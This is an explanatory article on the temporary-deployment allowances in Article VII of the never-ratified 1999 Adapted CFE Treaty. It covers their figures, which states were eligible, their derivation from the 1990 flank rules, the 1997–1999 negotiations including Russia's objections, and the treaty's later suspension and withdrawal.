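# Temporary deployments above territorial ceilings in the 1999 Adapted CFE Agreement

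## What the treaty limited and why it allowed exceptions

The states of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited five kinds of heavy weapon, known as treaty-limited equipment, between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles (ACVs), artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. On 19 November 1999, thirty states signed the Agreement on Adaptation in Istanbul, which would have replaced the limits on the two alliances with limits on each state. The adapted treaty, the 1990 text as the Agreement would have changed it, never entered into force.

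Article VII of the adapted treaty let a state temporarily exceed the cap on tanks, ACVs and artillery on its territory. The caps were a response to problems with the 1990 limits.

### Limits by bloc and by zone

Under the 1990 treaty, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks in the treaty area, the same number of artillery pieces, and 30,000 ACVs. It could also have 2,000 attack helicopters and 6,800 combat aircraft there. The members of each alliance divided these totals among themselves. No single state could hold more than about a third of the weapons in the area, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

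The treaty also restricted where states could station the ground weapons. The Arms Control Association, in *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, compares the arrangement to a shooting target, with four nested zones. The innermost zone, which included Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Low Countries, had the lowest limits. A separate flank zone, with its own stricter limits, covered the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, including parts of Russia.

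The 1990 CFE Treaty succeeded in reducing the number of weapons. In *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States* (2002), Zdzislaw Lachowski of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts 201,005 weapons in November 1990 and 130,813 five years later. The Warsaw Pact had more to destroy because it had started with more.

The Warsaw Pact, one of the treaty's two sides, had since dissolved. The Soviet Union had broken up, and eight successor states had divided its share of the weapons. The treaty still limited the total for each of the original groups. A state could raise its own limit on 90 days' notice, but only if its group's total stayed within bounds. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still shared a total with Russia when they joined NATO in 1999. *Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1999), a White House fact sheet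 from the day of signature, listed the end of this group requirement among the gains of the new agreement.

The zone limits were just as outdated. Lachowski explains that the flank zone was meant to keep armies that withdrew equipment from Central Europe from massing it at the edges of the treaty area. The southern flank had been a rear area for the Soviet Union, but it became Russia's front line towards the Caucasus, and from late 1994 Russia was fighting a war in Chechnya, inside the zone. The parties redrew the zone in 1996 to give Russia more room, but Russia exceeded the new limits too.

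### Two ceilings for each state

The adapted treaty replaced the groups and nested zones with limits for each state. A state's national ceiling was the most equipment it could own across the treaty area. Its territorial ceiling was the most ground equipment, domestic and foreign combined, allowed on its territory. Territorial ceilings covered only tanks, ACVs and artillery because NATO refused Russia's repeated requests for similar caps on aircraft and helicopters. The United States and Canada have no territory in the area, so they received only national ceilings. The United States could own 1,812 tanks in Europe, but they all had to fit within the territorial ceilings of the countries hosting them.

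Headroom is the gap between a territorial ceiling and the equipment present on that territory. Poland's national and territorial ceilings for tanks, for example, were both 1,730. If 1,500 Polish tanks and no foreign ones were in the country, the headroom would be 230. If allies then brought in 200 tanks, it would fall to 30. Poland could then add only 30 tanks at home, even though it would still own 230 fewer than its national ceiling permitted. It could station its full 1,730 there only if all the allied tanks left.

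The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), gave Germany a national ceiling of 3,444 tanks and a territorial ceiling of 4,704. Germany could keep its full national entitlement at home and still have room for 1,260 foreign tanks. Luxembourg was the most unusual case, with a national ceiling of zero and a territorial ceiling of 143 tanks, all of which would have to be foreign.

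Most states were in Poland's position. Of the 28 with territory in the area, 19 had territorial ceilings equal to their national ceilings in all three ground categories, including Russia, Ukraine and every former member of the Warsaw Pact. Lachowski concludes that such a state must lower its national limits before it can host foreign equipment. This is slightly stricter than the text, because Article V counts the weapons actually present. A host could therefore keep its national ceiling unchanged if it left enough of it unused.

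According to Lachowski, Russia valued the equal ceilings as a barrier to NATO ground forces in the new member states. But in January 2002 the parties together held some 29,000 fewer weapons than the adapted treaty would have allowed. That total covers all thirty states and all five weapon categories, including aircraft, so it does not show how much headroom any one country had. It suggests, though, that a fair number of hosts could have taken in some foreign equipment without scrapping anything.

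Two states, Russia and Ukraine, also had limits on part of their territory. Russia could have 6,350 tanks on its European territory, with no more than 1,300 of them in an area made up of most of the Leningrad Military District and part of the North Caucasus Military District. Ukraine could have 4,080, with no more than 400 of them in the Odessa region. These territorial subceilings were what remained of the flank zone.

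### Why the caps needed exceptions

A state can move its equipment freely if a treaty limits only how much it owns, but every border crossing matters when the treaty limits how much is present in each country. A Dutch brigade that drove into Germany in 1993 did not affect the totals under the 1990 limits, because it stayed within the same alliance total and the same innermost zone. Under the adapted treaty, the same brigade would have counted toward Germany's ceiling, and entering a country already at its ceiling would have been a breach.

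Without an exception, a country whose national and territorial ceilings are equal, and whose own forces fill them, would have to move some of its own tanks out to let allied tanks in. That is inconvenient for routine training. It is worse in a crisis, when a government that fears an attack wants its own army at full strength and its allies' brigades beside it. The White House fact sheet described the ceilings as set "at levels appropriate to peacetime stability", with room to exceed them for training or for reinforcement in a crisis.

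Both NATO and Russia needed exceptions. In the autumn of 1999, weeks before the signing, Russia announced that the fighting in Chechnya had forced it over the flank limits. No foreign army was involved, because a state with a cap on part of its own territory can exceed it by moving its own troops from one province to another.

The adapted treaty left some equipment out of the count. Weapons in transit did not count toward the ceilings of the countries they crossed, and weapons on a peace operation under a decision of the United Nations Security Council or the OSCE were also exempt. Neither exemption was much use for reinforcing an ally. Equipment in transit to a destination within the treaty area could not put the destination country over its ceiling, except as Article VII allowed.

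Could a state not simply raise its ceiling? It could, under paragraphs 4 to 6 of Article V, but the procedure was built for slow change:

- One or more other states had to cut their own territorial ceilings in the same category by the same amount, and notify everyone of their consent.
- Within each five-year period between review conferences, a state could add 40 tanks, 60 ACVs and 20 artillery pieces, or 20 percent of its ceiling if that was more, but never above 150 tanks, 250 ACVs and 100 artillery pieces.
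- It had to notify all other parties at least 90 days before the change took effect.
- Anything above the five-year limit needed the consent of every other party, and a single objection within 60 days was enough to stop it.

Suppose Poland, already at its ceiling of 1,730 tanks, had wanted room for 200 allied tanks. Twenty percent of that ceiling is 346, which is above the upper limit of 150, so Poland could have added only 150 without risking a veto. For those 150, it would have had to find a state willing to lower its own ceiling by the same number, and then wait three months. Any party, including Russia, could have vetoed the other 50. The new ceilings would have stayed in force until changed again, so the state that gave up 150 could have recovered them only by the same procedure in reverse.

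In political declarations made alongside the Agreement, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Belarus, Germany and Ukraine promised not to raise their territorial ceilings. These states were in the middle of Europe, where a crisis between NATO and Russia would most likely have called for reinforcement. Flank states could raise their ceilings only if other flank states lowered theirs. Lachowski calls raising ceilings permanently "cumbersome" and reports that temporary deployments were more expedient, especially for exercises and security crises.

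Article VII therefore provided two allowances. The smaller, which the negotiators called a basic temporary deployment, let a host exceed its ceilings by up to 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces. An exceptional temporary deployment could be three times as large, but it required "exceptional circumstances" and was open only to some states. Even the smaller allowance gave a host slightly more tanks than the permanent procedure could in five years, and no other state had to cut anything in return.

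The treaty set no maximum period for a temporary deployment, although it fixed the amount of equipment allowed down to the single artillery piece. The Arms Control Association and NTI both note that the text does not define "temporary".

### Signed, and never in force

Article VII never took legal effect. Under Article 31, the Agreement was to enter into force ten days after all thirty signatories had deposited their ratifications with the Netherlands, the treaty's depositary. Belarus ratified first, in July 2000, followed by Russia and Kazakhstan. Ukraine also ratified but had not deposited its ratification, according to a November 2023 account by the Arms Control Association. The other 26 signatories did not ratify, and the 1990 treaty, with its blocs and zones, remained in force.

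NATO members at first held back from ratifying the adapted treaty because of Russia's forces on the flank. By Russia's own figures, which Lachowski collects, Russia had 3,534 ACVs in the area of its subceiling in October 1999, a month before it signed an agreement that would allow 2,140. By December 2001 it had 2,044, and was under the limits for tanks and artillery too. NATO accepted in 2002 that Russia had met the limits, but its members still declined to ratify until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia said it was illegitimate to link ratification to the withdrawals. It also complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which were about to join NATO, were under no limits. They could not join the 1990 treaty because it had no accession clause, and the adapted treaty, which had one, was not in force.

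In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the 1990 treaty, and on 12 December it stopped providing data and admitting inspectors. The treaty has a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension. NATO states continued to apply the treaty for another four years. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspectors, though the United States said it would keep to the numerical limits.

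Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023 and left the treaty on 7 November, according to the depositary's record in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. NTI dates the withdrawal to 10 May, when Russia announced it. On the day Russia left, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty in turn. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, said that the United States would suspend its obligations towards every other party from 7 December, and gave a fundamental change of circumstances as the legal ground. Giveh and Kimball (2023), in *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*, report that the State Department expected a military benefit from "removing restrictions that impact planning, deployments, and exercises". Article VII had been drafted to make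 room for deployments and exercises.

Several governments deliberately suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing from it. France told the depositary that it wanted to keep open the possibility of resuming the treaty, and Germany and Türkiye wrote in similar terms. Others followed over the next two years. Belarus, which had suspended the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic in October 2023, suspended it towards all parties in June 2024. The latest notice in the Dutch government's treaty database came from Kazakhstan in December 2025. The database lists no declaration for Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine. The 1990 treaty still formally exists, but Russia is no longer a party and most of the remaining parties no longer apply it.

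There is little sign that anyone means to revive the treaty. In November 2026 European diplomats told the Financial Times that they were ready to discuss old conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026), which summarises the story, mentions limits on missile deployments and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, but not the CFE Treaty. On 5 December Yulia Zhdanova, who heads Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, ruled out talks with the West on conventional weapons until the causes of the present crisis were resolved. Sputnik Brasil, the Russian state outlet that carried the interview, added in *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) that only four countries had ever ratified the adapted treaty.

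## The size of the two allowances and which states could use them

Article VII, paragraph 1, of the adapted treaty gave states the right to exceed their territorial ceilings "on a temporary basis" for military exercises and for temporary deployments. The clause on deployments contains the amounts. Footnotes to the Protocol on Territorial Ceilings, the part of the treaty that lists each state's ceilings, settle which states could have the larger amount. In the text of the Agreement published by the OSCE, the largest permitted excess is:

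| Allowance | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic temporary deployment | 153 | 241 | 140 |
| Exceptional temporary deployment | 459 | 723 | 420 |

The three numbers in each row are separate limits. A host that needed no extra artillery could not have more tanks instead.

Dunay and Zellner, in *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, roughly equate the smaller allowance with the equipment of a brigade and the larger with that of two divisions. Lachowski describes the larger one as three brigades or two NATO-type divisions. These can only be approximations, because a division normally contains several brigades, and three brigades split between two divisions would be one and a half each. Article VII does not mention brigades or divisions, so a deployment of 153 tanks with no artillery would have been as lawful as a complete brigade.

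The allowance limited only the excess over the ceiling, so the visiting force could be larger than the allowance if the host was below its ceiling. In the earlier example, where Poland has 1,500 of its own tanks at home and a ceiling of 1,730, the headroom is 230 tanks. Its allies could therefore bring in 383 tanks under the basic allowance and 689 under the exceptional one.

Article VII made no exception to the national ceilings. Any American tanks sent to Poland would still have counted toward the 1,812 that the United States could own in Europe. The allowances therefore let states concentrate equipment in one country without raising the total allowed in the treaty area.

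The national ceilings also explain why a state could "host" a deployment above its territorial ceiling but could "conduct or host" one above a subceiling. No state's national ceiling could be higher than its territorial ceiling, so a state that kept to its national ceiling could exceed the territorial one only if foreign equipment was also present. A subceiling covered only part of a country, so Russia or Ukraine could exceed one with its own forces.

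### One allowance for exercises and deployments

Exercises and temporary deployments drew on the same allowance, so a host had to keep the total excess from all of those on its territory within its limit. Norway's limit was 153 tanks above its ceiling. If an exercise used 100 of those, a deployment at the same time could add only 53 more.

It is less clear whether an exercise on its own could use the larger figures. The clause on exercises refers to the numbers in the clause on deployments and in the Protocol, which for a state such as Hungary include 459 tanks. But the larger figures also required "exceptional circumstances", and an exercise planned months ahead would be unlikely to qualify. The Arms Control Association's *CFE Parties Outline Adapted Treaty; Limits to Allow NATO Growth*, a report on the preliminary agreement of 30 March 1999, puts exercises under the basic figures, which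 seems the better reading. An exercise held alongside a deployment could take an eligible host beyond 153 tanks, and a paragraph of Article VII covers that case.

Exercises and temporary deployments shared one allowance, so calling a deployment an exercise would not have let a government exceed its ceiling by a larger amount. An exercise that stayed over the ceiling for more than 42 days would have counted as a temporary deployment.

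### Where the figures came from

The negotiators reused all six numbers from Article V of the 1990 treaty. In that article, as published by NTI, the numbers applied only to the flank zone.

Subparagraph (A) of that article limited each bloc to 4,700 tanks, 5,900 ACVs and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units in the zone. Subparagraph (B) let the members of a bloc temporarily send up to 459 more tanks, 723 more ACVs and 420 more artillery pieces to their own side of the flank. These were totals for a whole bloc, since they applied "for each group of States Parties". Subparagraph (C) allowed no more than a third of each total to go to any one state, which was 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces.

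According to *Article III*, an American article-by-article analysis of the 1990 treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the one-third limit was meant to constrain Soviet forces in the flank zone. Without it, the Soviet Union could have used its bloc's entire allowance on its own territory.

The same analysis explains why some people called subparagraph (B) the "flow" rule. Suppose that NATO had its full 20,000 tanks in Europe, with 15,300 outside the flank and 4,700 in it. NATO could not bring another 459 from North America, because that would exceed the overall limit. It could only move 459 from outside the flank into it, leaving 14,841 outside and 5,159 inside. The national ceilings in the adapted treaty had a similar effect.

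The 1999 Agreement kept the 1990 numbers but gave each state its own allowance, regardless of what its neighbours were hosting at the time. Under the 1990 treaty, the states of a bloc had to share one total. NATO had four members in the flank zone (Norway, Iceland, Greece and Turkey), so if three of them each took a full third, nothing remained for the fourth. The Warsaw Pact had three (Bulgaria, Romania and the Soviet Union), whose full shares would have used up its total exactly. After the Soviet Union broke up, eight states had to share the eastern total.

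Under the 1990 treaty, 459 extra tanks was the total for a bloc, so no single state in the flank could have received that many. The adapted treaty allowed a single state to receive all 459, but only if it was outside the flank. Dunay and Zellner find both sets of figures, and the exclusion of the flank from the larger set, in a NATO proposal of 22 June 1998.

This made the exception much larger in relation to the limit. An extra 459 tanks would have raised a bloc's flank limit of 4,700 by about 10 percent, but Hungary's ceiling of 835 by 55 percent. The figure was chosen for one bloc's half of the flank, so it was probably not a measured estimate of what Hungary might need in a crisis. More likely, the negotiators reused numbers that all thirty states had already accepted.

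### Which states had which allowance

The Protocol on Territorial Ceilings marks each entry in its table with a footnote. Footnote 4 limits deployments above the ceiling to the basic figures, and footnote 5 limits them to the exceptional figures. Of the 28 states with territory in the area, 18 had footnote 5 for their territory as a whole and 10 had footnote 4.

| Territory | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery pieces |
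|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Kazakhstan, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Russia, Slovakia, Spain, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 459 | 723 | 420 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Romania, Turkey | 153 | 241 | 140 |
| Ukraine's subceiling (Odessa region) | 153 | 241 | 140 |
| Russia's subceiling (flank area) | 153 | none | 140 |

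The ten states in the second row are the flank states apart from Russia and Ukraine. Moldova was entitled to the basic allowance but renounced the right to host any temporary deployment. Lachowski lists the restriction to brigade-sized deployments and a rule against any build-up of forces among the principles by which the negotiators carried the old flank rules into the new treaty.

The restriction applied to NATO members as well as to former Soviet republics, and the extra tanks allowed to NATO members did not correspond to the danger they faced. Norway, which borders Russia, could go from 170 tanks to 323, while Portugal, at the other end of the continent, could go from 300 to 759.

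The flank states also had little room for foreign equipment within their ordinary ceilings. Boese writes in *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* that they all set their territorial ceilings equal to their national ones, but the treaty's tables show that Norway was an exception. Even with Norway's own forces at full strength, its territorial ceilings left room for 7 foreign ACVs and 66 foreign artillery pieces, but no foreign tanks.

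Russia and Ukraine appear twice because the larger allowance applied to their territory as a whole but not to their subceilings. In Article VII, the sentence granting the basic amount covers "territorial ceilings and territorial subceilings", while the next sentence, granting the exceptional amount, mentions only "a territorial ceiling". The consolidated English text that the Netherlands published, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa*, has the same wording, and footnote 4 confirms it.

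The larger allowance was probably of little use to Russia. Russia could use it only if foreign equipment took the total on its territory over its ceiling of 6,350 tanks, and few states were likely to send it hundreds of tanks. Russia also did not need an allowance to concentrate its own forces outside the flank area. It could have moved 500 tanks from the Moscow region to Kaliningrad, on the Polish border, without changing the number on its territory. Only a political pledge of "due restraint" discouraged such a move. The basic allowance in the flank area was much more useful, because Russia could fill it with its own tanks.

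The treaty's own table is more reliable for looking up a particular state than Lachowski's version, which gives Hungary the footnotes that belong to the flank states and has no footnotes for Greece, Belgium or France. Those errors would limit Hungary to 988 tanks, when the correct figure is 1,294. In his discussion, Lachowski correctly reports that Hungary and other Central European states reserved the right to host exceptional deployments.

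### No extra ACVs in Russia's flank area

Footnote 4 alone would have allowed Russia 241 extra ACVs in its flank area. But footnote 1, which defines the area, bars Russia from using Article VII to exceed the ACV subceiling, whether for exercises or for deployments. No other entry in the table has such a restriction.

According to the Arms Control Association, Russia gave up temporary deployments of armoured combat vehicles in this area as part of a bargain in the agreement of 30 March 1999. In return, the other states agreed to raise its limit for these vehicles there from 1,380 to 2,140. Russia also had to reduce its forces in Georgia and withdraw its equipment from Moldova.

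On the numbers alone, Russia did well. Its permanent limit rose by 760 ACVs, and it gave up the option of exceeding that limit temporarily by 241. The old limit plus the basic allowance would have let it deploy 1,621 ACVs temporarily, 519 fewer than it could now have all year round.

The bar on exceeding the limit for armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) reduced Russia's flexibility. If Russia filled its subceilings, it could reinforce the area with 153 tanks and 140 artillery pieces, but with none of the ACVs that carry the infantry. To bring in a complete brigade, it would have had to keep its ACVs about 240 below the limit beforehand. ACVs were also the category in which Russia was furthest over the new limits in the autumn of 1999, during the fighting in Chechnya.

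### A fixed number on top of very different ceilings

The allowance was a fixed number, the same for every state in a tier. Its effect therefore depended on the ceiling underneath. Adding the largest permitted excess to the ceilings in the Protocol gives the following, with the increase in brackets:

| Territory | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4,704 to 5,163 (10%) | 6,772 to 7,495 (11%) | 3,407 to 3,827 (12%) |
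| Hungary | 835 to 1,294 (55%) | 1,700 to 2,423 (43%) | 840 to 1,260 (50%) |
| Kazakhstan | 50 to 509 (918%) | 200 to 923 (362%) | 100 to 520 (420%) |
| Georgia | 220 to 373 (70%) | 220 to 461 (110%) | 285 to 425 (49%) |
| Iceland | 0 to 153 | 0 to 241 | 0 to 140 |
| Russia's flank area | 1,300 to 1,453 (12%) | 2,140 (no increase) | 1,680 to 1,820 (8%) |

The exception was a modest addition to Germany's high ceiling, but it was about nine times Kazakhstan's ordinary limit on tanks, which applied only to the small part of the country west of the Ural River. Iceland has no army and its ceiling was zero, so any allied tank there would have had to be deployed under Article VII, unless it was in transit or on a peace operation.

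Georgia was the most practical case, because the foreign equipment was already there. Boese counts 141 Russian tanks, 481 ACVs and 166 artillery pieces at four bases there in 1999. In the *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia* (1999), signed two days before the Agreement, Russia promised to reduce its equipment in Georgia to no more than 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces by the end of 2000. It was already below the tank limit but had to remove 240 ACVs and 26 artillery pieces.

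Article VII used the basic figures to limit how far the total Georgian and Russian equipment in Georgia could exceed the ceiling. The joint statement used the same figures to limit the Russian equipment alone, even if Georgia's own army was small enough that the total stayed under the ceiling. If Georgia had filled its ceiling with its own tanks and Russia had kept the full 153, both limits would have been reached, at a total of 373 tanks.

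The treaty could have set the temporary allowance as a percentage of each state's ceiling, as it did for permanent increases. The 20 percent rule for permanent increases, with its minimum of 60 ACVs, would have let Georgia add 44 tanks, 60 ACVs and 57 artillery pieces in five years. A temporary allowance of 20 percent, with no minimum or maximum, would have given Germany 940 extra tanks, Georgia 44 and Iceland none. Giving Georgia 153 extra tanks would have required about 70 percent, which would have allowed Germany almost 3,300.

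The fixed number makes sense if the purpose was to let allies help a threatened country. A brigade needs about as many tanks in Georgia as in Germany, and a small state is more likely to need an allied brigade. A percentage would have given the most help to the countries that already had the most tanks.

A fixed number is much less suited to the ceilings' other purpose, preventing local concentrations of force. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had been at war in the early 1990s, each had ceilings of 220 tanks, 220 ACVs and 285 artillery pieces. A full basic deployment to one of them would have put 373 tanks on its territory, compared with 220 on the other's, and more than twice as many ACVs. The other state had the same right but could use it only if an ally was willing to send a brigade.

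The fixed number also stayed the same when a state lowered its ceiling. If Hungary had cut its ceiling by 100 tanks, to 735, the most it could host in exceptional circumstances would have fallen by 100, to 1,194. The extra 459 tanks would then have been 62 percent of the ceiling, up from 55 percent. If the allowance had instead been set at 55 percent of the ceiling, it would have shrunk too, and the maximum would have fallen by 155. Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had all promised to lower their ceilings within a few years, so the allowance would grow relative to the ceilings of the countries Russia was most concerned about.

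## How the allowances added up and why Russia objected

Article VII limited how far each host could exceed its ceilings, but not the total amount of foreign equipment in a region. The adapted treaty gave states other ways to host allied forces, and neighbouring states could all use their allowances at once. In July 1998 a Russian admiral added up what this would permit in Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary, which were about to join NATO. The dispute over such calculations lasted until March 1999.

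### Other ways to host foreign equipment

The simplest way to host allied forces was to use headroom, the unused room under a host's territorial ceiling. An ally could fill it for as long as the host liked, without using Article VII. Zellner and Dunay (1998), in *When the Past Meets the Future*, point out that even a freeze on the ceilings of NATO's new members would have left this possibility open. A state that cut its own forces but kept its territorial ceiling would make permanent room for foreign ones.

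NATO's total holdings were well below its proposed ceilings. According to a table in the Arms Control Association's *Endgame* (1999), the 16 members and the three newcomers held 16,540 tanks at the start of 1999, and their proposed national ceilings came to 19,096. Holdings were below the ceilings by 2,556 tanks, 6,602 ACVs and 3,126 artillery pieces. These figures cover what the allies could own anywhere in the treaty area, so they do not show how many more weapons could be placed in any one country. They explain why Russia kept asking for limits based on the weapons that states actually had.

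The exemption for equipment in transit had time limits. The OSCE's *Istanbul Document 1999* (1999), which contains the Agreement and the political pledges that accompanied it, allowed the equipment to spend no more than 42 days in all the transited countries together, and no more than 21 in any one of them or in an area with a subceiling. It set no limit on the amount of equipment in transit to a destination outside the treaty area.

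The exemption for peace operations had no numerical limit and lasted as long as the UN or OSCE decision behind the operation specified. The Arms Control Association's report on the agreement of 30 March 1999 describes peace operations as subject to the basic limits of 153, 241 and 140, but the signed text exempts them.

This was potentially the largest exemption, but Russia had little reason to fear it. Russia has a veto in the Security Council, and the OSCE decides by consensus, so NATO could not have used the exemption against Russia's wishes. An operation without a UN or OSCE mandate, such as NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, would not have qualified, and any tanks sent for it would have counted toward the ceilings.

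A host could combine all of these with a temporary deployment. In the earlier example, where Poland has 1,500 of its own tanks at home, the headroom and the exceptional allowance would bring the total to 2,189. If Poland's allies also sent 200 tanks across it to Slovakia, there could be 2,389 tanks on Polish soil for up to three weeks, but the 200 in transit would not count toward Poland's limits. They would count in Slovakia once they arrived. If the Slovak army already filled its ceiling of 478, the arriving tanks would use 200 of Slovakia's own allowance of 459.

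Since each host had its own allowance, Article VII also permitted several exceptional deployments at once. Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary could together have exceeded their ceilings by 1,377 tanks, 2,169 ACVs and 1,260 artillery pieces. NATO would have had to find this equipment within its members' national ceilings, but it would have had little difficulty doing so, since 1,377 tanks were about 8 percent of those the 19 allies already had in Europe.

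### Washington and Bonn

The negotiations opened in Vienna on 21 January 1997. Russia wanted to prevent most of this from the start. As Zellner and Dunay recount, it had three demands:

- a collective cap on NATO's forces, however many members the alliance took in;
- ceilings no higher than the weapons each state had held on 16 November 1995, which would have cut NATO's limits by 19 to 36 percent, depending on the category, and Russia's by 5 to 14 percent;
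- a ban on stationing foreign forces anywhere that had none on that date.

The ban would have kept NATO's forces out of Poland while letting Russian forces stay in Georgia and Armenia.

NATO's proposal of 20 February 1997 replaced all this with national and territorial ceilings. It would have frozen the territorial ceilings in a belt of Central Europe that included the Russian region of Kaliningrad, and it allowed exceptions for exercises, peace operations and temporary deployments. Russia gave way in stages. In May it said it would consider territorial ceilings, strictly limited stationing of forces in new places, and rules for temporarily exceeding the ceilings. In July it dropped the collective cap. On 23 July the thirty states agreed on the outline of the new treaty. They accepted the three exceptions in principle, but Boese reports in *CFE Parties Agree on 'Basic Elements' For Negotiating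 Adaptation Accord* that they still had to negotiate what the exceptions would mean and how to verify them.

The negotiations then stalled for almost a year, mainly because NATO members disagreed with each other. From the autumn of 1997 the United States, with support from Britain, Spain and to some extent Poland, pressed for more freedom to move forces. Germany thought this would undo what the new ceilings had achieved. Its foreign ministry described its aim as "reliably preventing destabilizing concentrations of armed forces everywhere in Europe".

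Dunay and Zellner regard the two aims as mutually exclusive, because the more stability a treaty provides, the fewer military options each state has. They blame the American position partly on a growing minority in Congress that distrusted conventional arms control, and on Pentagon officials who saw it as pointless after the end of the Soviet Union. They clearly sympathize with Germany, but the American position had a better argument behind it than they allow. A limit that prevents an attacker from massing forces also prevents a defender from doing so, and the countries that most needed reinforcement were the new members, which had hardly any allied forces on their soil. In May 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told NATO's foreign ministers that no step in the negotiations should "relegate any future members to second class status".

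### NATO's proposal and Kuznetsov's sum

The United States largely prevailed. NATO's proposal of 22 June 1998 contained both allowances, with the figures that later went into Article VII. It also included a right for each state to raise its territorial ceilings if another state lowered its own. The increase could be up to 150 tanks, 250 ACVs and 100 artillery pieces, or 20 percent of the ceiling if that was less.

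Dunay and Zellner find only two traces of the German position: states should use their headroom before making a temporary deployment, and they should aim to prevent any threatening "broader or concurrent build-up". The second seems to restrict simultaneous deployments, but the United States maintained that all countries could host exceptional deployments at the same time.

Russia accepted the basic allowance but rejected the exceptional one. On 7 July, a spokesman for its foreign ministry called the proposals "very one-sided", according to Boese in *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*. About a week later, at a NATO-Russia meeting of arms control experts, Admiral Kuznetsov presented a calculation that NATO could add 1,799 tanks, 4,142 ACVs and 2,142 artillery pieces in Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary if it used its headroom, raised the ceilings and made both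 kinds of temporary deployment.

Dunay and Zellner give the totals but not the working. Some of it can be reconstructed by subtracting three exceptional deployments and comparing the remainder with the largest ceiling increases that NATO had proposed for three states:

| | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuznetsov's total | 1,799 | 4,142 | 2,142 |
| Three exceptional deployments | 1,377 | 2,169 | 1,260 |
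| Remainder | 422 | 1,973 | 882 |
| Three full ceiling increases | 450 | 750 | 300 |

Exceptional deployments account for about three-quarters of the tanks but only a little over half of the ACVs and artillery. Kuznetsov cannot have added a full basic deployment to each exceptional one, because that would make 1,836 tanks, more than his total. He was right not to, since the exceptional allowance included the basic one.

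The remainder should consist of ceiling increases and headroom, and the figures for ACVs and artillery are consistent with this. Subtracting the ceiling increases leaves 1,223 ACVs and 582 artillery pieces, or 23 and 18 percent of the three countries' ceilings in 1999. Headroom of that size is plausible because the gap between holdings and proposed national ceilings across the whole alliance was 21 percent for ACVs and 16 percent for artillery.

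The tank figures do not match this calculation, because three full ceiling increases would come to 450, which is 28 more than the remainder even if the three countries had no headroom. Kuznetsov may have assumed smaller increases for tanks, or none. NATO was still proposing to freeze these countries' ceilings, and under a freeze all 422 tanks would be headroom. But a freeze would also have applied to ACVs and artillery, and their headroom would then have to be 38 and 27 percent of the ceilings, well above the alliance's average. The exact method cannot be determined from the totals.

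His sum was a maximum. Reaching it would have required other states to give up part of their own ceilings and three governments to declare exceptional circumstances at about the same time. It also would not have given NATO superiority in tanks over Russia. The three countries' 1999 ceilings plus three exceptional deployments come to 4,899 tanks, while Russia could have 6,350 on its European territory and its ally Belarus another 1,800.

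Still, a general staff has reason to plan for what a treaty permits, and the territorial ceilings were meant to make those maximums low and predictable. Kuznetsov objected that NATO could combine headroom, ceiling increases and temporary deployments, which it had proposed separately and which might each look moderate alone. The proposal also gave Russia only the basic figures in the flank zone, where, according to the Arms Control Association's *Parties Aim to Complete CFE by November 1999* (1998), Russia claimed to face serious threats.

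### Russia's offer and NATO's promise

On 6 October 1998 Russia softened its position. Its representative in Vienna said that it could accept a doubled basic deployment if hosts used their headroom, and that under certain conditions it might even discuss the exceptional one. Doubling the basic figures gives 306 tanks, 482 ACVs and 280 artillery pieces, which is two-thirds of what NATO wanted.

Germany then proposed a compromise, which was to measure an exceptional deployment from the equipment actually present in a country instead of from its ceiling. With 1,500 tanks of its own, Poland could have had at most 1,959 in the country, compared with 2,189 under NATO's proposal. The difference of 230 is Poland's headroom. The German rule would have stopped a host from adding its headroom to its allowance, which was a large part of what worried Russia. The United States and some smaller NATO members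 rejected the rule because they feared it would limit reinforcements. Their concern was reasonable, because a country that had reduced its army would have been allowed fewer tanks in a crisis than a neighbour that had not.

In the end, NATO promised not to use temporary deployments to station combat forces permanently. The 16 members and the three invited countries made this commitment in NATO's *Statement On CFE* (1998), issued on 8 December. They declared that exceptional deployments would not be routine or directed against any specific country. They would use all available headroom before exceeding a ceiling, and would "seek to prevent any potentially threatening broader or concurrent build-up". They also reserved the right to use the exceptional allowance and the headroom in full.

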